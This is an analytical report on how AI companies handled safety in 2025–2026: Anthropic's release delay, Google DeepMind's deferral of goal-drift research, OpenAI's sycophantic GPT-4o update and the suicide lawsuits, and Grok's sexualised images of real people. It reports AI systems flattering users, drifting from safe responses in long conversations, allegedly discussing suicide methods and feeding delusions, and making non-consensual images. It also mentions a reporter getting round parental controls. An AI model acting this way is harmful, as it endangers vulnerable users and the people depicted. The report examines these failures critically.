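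### Anthropic's delay in November

The company used this freedom nine months after removing the promise. On November 30, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

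Press accounts differ on what the six-week delay covers. CyberScoop describes a delay in releasing Anthropic's latest model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes a delay in training. These accounts are compatible because Amodei wrote of more than one delay. Anthropic could extend either delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

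This case is unusual because a company publicly admitted that a safeguard was not ready and delayed the product. Anthropic had finished its automated method for finding jailbreaks less than two months earlier. But finding jailbreaks more effectively doesn't fix them, and the November delay also concerned hacking and unauthorised actions by the model.

Amodei said that the decision was proactive and that no particular incident had caused it. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that build and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The scale of the transfer suggests that the safety teams had been too small for the models the company was about to release.

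The delay does not appear to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is a poor measure of a delay's effect, and six weeks is a short delay, but the rise is evidence against the assumption that investors will always punish a company for stopping.

Amodei does not think voluntary delays are enough. He favours a law that would block the training and release of new models until the matching safeguards exist, and suggests a federal body could decide when a pause is warranted. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try this with a two-week wait.

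Such a rule would apply to the whole industry a condition like the one Anthropic removed from its own policy in February. It would also give developers a fixed amount of time to catch up on safeguards. But Anthropic's two weeks would add little if new protections take as long to build as the ASL-3 classifiers did.

### The decision to defer goal drift

In a 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues set aside some dangers that seemed too remote for research. One of these, *goal drift*, can now be checked. Goal drift means that a model's aims change while it works. For example, a model might learn new concepts during a long task, so that its old goals no longer fit its new picture of the world. Developers would have trained and tested the model with its earlier goals, so their evidence that it was safe might no longer apply.

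Shah and colleagues gave several reasons for waiting. Models could improve their answers by reasoning for longer, but they seemed far from being able to revise their basic concepts this way. The design of current models also limits how much step-by-step reasoning they can do. A 2020 forecast had also predicted that AI would probably lag behind people for a long time in *meta-learning*, the ability to learn new things quickly from little information.

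As evidence of that lag, the paper cited ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. This evidence was already weakening when the paper appeared in April 2025. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on the original puzzles, though it used an enormous amount of computing power.

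The puzzles no longer show a lag. In 2026, Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at about 52 cents per puzzle, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified both results.

The test's designers responded with a harder version. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the first two versions tested whether a system could infer a rule from fixed examples. The third puts the system in an unfamiliar interactive environment without telling it the objective, so it has to explore, work out how things behave, choose a goal and plan how to reach it. Choosing goals without instructions is more closely related to the worry about goal drift than solving a puzzle is.

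When the test was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the setup the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models fairly, and 99.9% in a setup that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's working memory. The result depends heavily on the tools around the model, but even the lower score is a very large rise for six months.

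The ARC-AGI scores have removed one of the paper's reasons for expecting the danger to be distant, but they do not prove that models now suffer from goal drift. A system can become good at puzzles without changing how it interprets its goal, and it may do well partly because developers train models on similar problems. The argument about the design of current models does not depend on ARC-AGI.

Shah and colleagues wrote that it was important "to continue to monitor AI capability at meta-learning" so that they would notice when the risk became more plausible. They expected many of their existing techniques to extend to goal drift. As of December 2026, Google DeepMind does not appear to have said publicly whether it has reconsidered, though it may have done so internally. The tracked level for loss of control in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework could catch some of the consequences,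 but it concerns what a model can do, not whether its aims change during a task.

The paper set no score or date for ending the deferral. A company that sets a capability threshold at least has to act when a model reaches it. Without one, nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell whether passing 95% on ARC-AGI should have prompted a review.

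## How companies responded to harms that had already appeared

A company that mitigates harms after observing them has to notice them and respond quickly, but it doesn't need a capability threshold to decide when to act. OpenAI had to do this when distressed people confided in ChatGPT, and xAI had to when people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of others. In both cases, the first warnings came months before the main safeguards.

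### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the product's main model. It was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

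OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The rollback was an easy safeguard to apply because OpenAI still had the older model.

The fault came from training. A model rewarded for pleasing people can learn to agree with them, and for this update OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

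Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked it. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

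OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). Staff had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI could also have run a basic test before the launch, similar to one in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma and colleagues asked AI assistants to comment on a text, sometimes adding that the user liked it and sometimes that the user disliked it. A model that praises the same text more in the first case is flattering the user.

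### Adam Raine and long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so the update can't explain his death. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they blame the design of GPT-4o itself and the rules OpenAI had written for it. OpenAI disputes their account.

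According to the complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign, and offered to draft a suicide note. The family says OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet OpenAI never ended a conversation. They argue that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT stop, because it refused requests for copyrighted books.

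The complaint also traces changes in OpenAI's rules. Guidelines from 2022 required the model to refuse requests for content that encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec. On mental health, it instructed the model to let users feel heard, to encourage them to seek support, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care, though the model still had to avoid encouraging or enabling it.

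The family says OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking to its product. A more charitable explanation is that a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person feeling rejected, while someone who keeps talking might accept a referral to a crisis line. But a rule against ending the conversation is safe only if the model's responses stay careful throughout.

GPT-4o did not reliably handle requests for self-harm instructions in longer conversations. The *First Amended Complaint* cites results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on these requests when testers asked a single question but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The family infers that OpenAI had relied on the easier, single-question test when it released GPT-4o.

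On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time" and gave no date. A few weeks earlier, it had also admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency.

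In August 2024, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o had already discussed the possibility that users would come to rely on the model emotionally. Two months later, the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. The danger to teenagers who become attached to chatbots was therefore public knowledge at about the time Adam began confiding in ChatGPT.

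OpenAI responded to the lawsuit in November 2025 by denying that it caused Adam's death and blaming his "misuse" of the product, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It noted that its terms forbid users from seeking advice on self-harm, and said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his pleas for help. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

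Whether OpenAI should have had better safeguards is a separate question from what caused his death. The chat logs in OpenAI's filing are sealed, so outsiders can't assess them. But a ban in the terms of service doesn't explain a missing safeguard, because OpenAI expected some users to have these conversations and had trained its models to handle them since early 2023.

### OpenAI's estimates and its new tests

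*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated what percentage of users showed signs of crisis. The table applies those percentages to the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in spring 2025. The last two columns show how often two versions of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in deliberately difficult test conversations.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number in 500 million | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
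|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 50% | 97% |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change considerably. The estimates cover people who showed signs of distress, many of whom would have been in distress anyway, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

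The test scores probably overstate the improvement, since OpenAI used its own definitions of good behaviour both to train the model and to grade it. Outside clinicians, who agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Even so, OpenAI made these gains within about seven weeks of releasing the earlier version of GPT-5 in August. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, so the company could probably have made some of these improvements before Adam died.

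In May 2025, after withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. Its standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the tests for future models.

Crises are hard to detect accurately because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, or 500 in every million. Suppose a detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. For every million messages, it would raise 495 correct alerts and 9,995 false ones, so about one alert in 21 would be right. If OpenAI called someone's parents or the police after every alert, it would alarm many people for no reason and expose private conversations. OpenAI cited privacy when it said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm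 cases to the police.

Repeated warnings from one account are easier to assess than a single alert. The Raines say flagged messages in Adam's account rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, which would have given a human reviewer far more to go on. OpenAI already had staff reviewing the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others, so it had a working example of how to do such a review.

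The detector could still miss obvious danger. The family says the detector gave Adam's last photograph a self-harm score of zero, although the image showed preparations for his suicide. This error weakens the family's claim that OpenAI had every capability it needed, but it doesn't excuse the company for ignoring the earlier flags.

In 2026, OpenAI began using safety summaries, which give the model context about risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reports that they improved safe responses by 39% in its suicide and self-harm tests on GPT-5.5 Instant. The summaries address the weakness the company admitted in August 2025, though again the only published evidence is its own.

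### Parental controls and age checks

The Raines asked for mandatory age verification, parental consent for minors and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI chose milder measures. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published a week after its August statement, OpenAI promised to introduce parental controls within a month and to send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. It released the controls at the end of September 2025. In January 2026, it began estimating users' ages from how they used ChatGPT so that it could apply stricter settings to likely minors.

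Age estimation is difficult because mistakes either leave children unprotected or restrict adults. Parental controls are much easier. Other consumer services had offered them for years, but OpenAI let teenagers use ChatGPT long before adding them.

The Raines consider the controls superficial because parents have to find them and turn them on. They cite a Washington Post reporter who got around the controls within minutes. OpenAI said at the launch that it would alert parents if it detected signs of acute distress, but a parent first has to link their account to the child's.

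Another family says that protections failed after these changes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on April 22, 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents allege that, 23 days before his death, he had asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life and nobody warned them. They also say ChatGPT had access to his age.

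In May 2026, OpenAI added a feature that lets ChatGPT contact another person if a user reports suicidal intentions. The company had said nine months earlier that it was exploring this. Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*, a Ukrainian report on a lawsuit over a 19-year-old's death, notes that some of these protections work only for adults who have agreed to them in advance.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

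The Raine case is now one of many. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

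A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under product liability law, families may be able to win by showing that ChatGPT's design was defective, even if OpenAI took reasonable care. The families argue that design choices such as encouraging emotional intimacy are defects. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from that stricter standard.

A related case against OpenAI is in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss his estate's suit merely because his mother's estate was suing in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for the deaths.

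State governments have also sued OpenAI: Florida in June 2026, and eight more states on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also object to how it collected children's data.

The states' complaints accuse OpenAI of neglecting both present harms and future risks. They cite suicides and bad medical advice as well as the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states also accuse the company of breaking a promise to devote more computing power to safety research.

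### Grok's images of real people

In the Grok case, the safeguard was simpler and the delay is harder to excuse. xAI owned both Grok and X, the social network where people post photographs, and users could ask Grok to alter a picture by replying to the post.

In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs on X, and that it responded with pictures of them in underwear or bikinis. In August, xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting. A reporter for The Verge found that it made topless videos of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. xAI's usage policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people.

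The surge in sexualised images began in late December 2025, soon after X added a button for editing posted pictures with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok produced about three million such images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted people in swimwear, so its total doesn't show how many real people Grok depicted without their consent, but even a small fraction of it would mean a very large number of victims.

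| Date in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 | X warned that it would punish users who prompted Grok to make illegal content |
| 9 | X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X |
| 14 | California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI; X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users |
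| 16 | California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented |
| 26 | The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X |

X first treated the images as misconduct by its users, then limited the tool to paying customers, and only then restricted what Grok would do. The restriction came more than five months after The Verge's report and about eight months after 404 Media's. In early February, after the restriction, Reuters reporters found Grok still produced sexualised images in most of their first attempts, even when they said the subject had not consented.

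It can be hard for a system to judge whether a photograph shows a real person, whether clothing is revealing, or whether someone has agreed to an edit. But xAI could at any point have taken the cruder step of turning off the editing of photographs of people until it had a better filter. Other companies already restricted such images. For example, the *First Amended Complaint* in the Raine case describes GPT-4o refusing to generate a picture of a famous public figure.

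xAI's safety framework, published in August 2025, did not help. Sexual images of real people are malicious use in the ordinary sense, but the framework focused on weapons and loss of control and set no threshold for such images. The European investigation asks something the framework didn't require, namely whether X assessed the risks of Grok's new functions before releasing them.

The European Union has since passed a law banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026, about 11 months after the surge on X, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law gives companies more time to deal with less visible harms by postponing the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

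### What a safety framework leaves out

OpenAI's account of the flattering update shows why it matters which risks a safety framework covers. The company had formal release checks for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but admitted that its review of a model's general behaviour was "less robust and formalized".

On April 15, 2025, nine days before it began releasing that update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its framework. The 2023 version had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations.

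The new framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These criteria help a company focus on catastrophes, but they are hard to meet for harms that reach people one at a time through separate conversations.

Keeping persuasion would probably not have helped with what happened that month, because OpenAI's tests mostly measured whether a model could change people's political opinions. Checking whether the model flattered users or made lonely people dependent on it would have required a different test. GPT-4o had received a "medium" rating for persuasion in 2024, which was low enough for release.

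Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Its threshold applies to a model that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said the change built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. Manipulation is now formally reviewed, but a chatbot that harms a few hundred vulnerable users without anyone intending it could still fall below the threshold.

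So neither framework would clearly have caught the problems with GPT-4o. OpenAI's later tests for emotional reliance are closer to what the affected users needed, but they are not part of its main framework. Companies can choose to include ordinary harms in their frameworks, as Cohere did with child sexual exploitation.

### Four explanations for the delays

The table compares when people knew about each danger with when the companies acted. The Raine family alleges the ChatGPT harm in the second and third rows.

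| Problem | Early warning | Known or alleged harm | Safeguard | Could it have come sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | Published tests in 2023; testers' doubts before the launch | Update of April 24–25, 2025 | Withdrawal from April 28; new tests afterwards | Yes |
| Weak protection in long conversations | OpenAI's report on emotional reliance, August 2024 | Adam Raine's death, April 11, 2025 | Improved GPT-5, October 2025; safety summaries, 2026 | Partly |
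| Few protections for teenagers | Character.AI lawsuit, October 2024 | Adam Raine's death | Parental controls, September 2025; age estimates, January 2026 | Parental controls, yes; age estimates, partly |
| Grok's sexual images | Press reports, May and August 2025 | Undressed images of women by May 2025 | Restrictions on January 9 and 14, 2026 | Yes |

OpenAI's record gives some support to the distraction argument, which holds that delays occurred because staff were occupied with future risks. The company's strictest checks concerned deliberate misuse and catastrophe, while its work on emotional reliance had not reached the launch process. But the *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week, including the work of the team that assesses catastrophic risks. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned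 that month and said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. His team should have had enough if work on future risks had been taking resources from work on present ones.

xAI fits this explanation even less. It was late with safeguards against biological weapons too, and it got failing grades for both existential safety and current harms in the Future of Life Institute's index. Its engineers were not neglecting women on X because they were busy preventing a pandemic. At OpenAI, the priorities written into the release process seem to have mattered more than any shortage of people.

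*Failure to foresee* explains part of OpenAI's delay. The company said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. A company can reasonably miss how quickly habits change, but OpenAI had written about emotional reliance in 2024 and had banned flattery in its own rules, so it failed to act on a risk it had already identified. xAI no longer needed foresight after May 2025, because the press had already reported the harm.

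Technical difficulty is a good explanation for some of what went wrong with ChatGPT. The effect of a model's safety training can weaken over a long conversation, trying to detect rare crises produces many false alarms, and even clinicians disagree about the best answer. But OpenAI could still have tested long conversations before August 2025, reviewed accounts with many warnings, and offered parental controls. The difficulty of building a precise filter doesn't explain why xAI left the Grok tool running without one.

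The remaining explanation, commercial pressure, has the most support across the two cases, although some of the evidence comes from people suing OpenAI. The Raines allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to the day before a Google event and overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. OpenAI says it released the flattering update because users liked it. That choice doesn't prove that executives knowingly put revenue ahead of safety, and the company withdrew the update within days. But user approval is a poor measure of safety when the model's fault is that it flatters users. At xAI, sexual content was a selling point, and when the images caused an outcry, X's first restriction still let anyone who paid use the tool.
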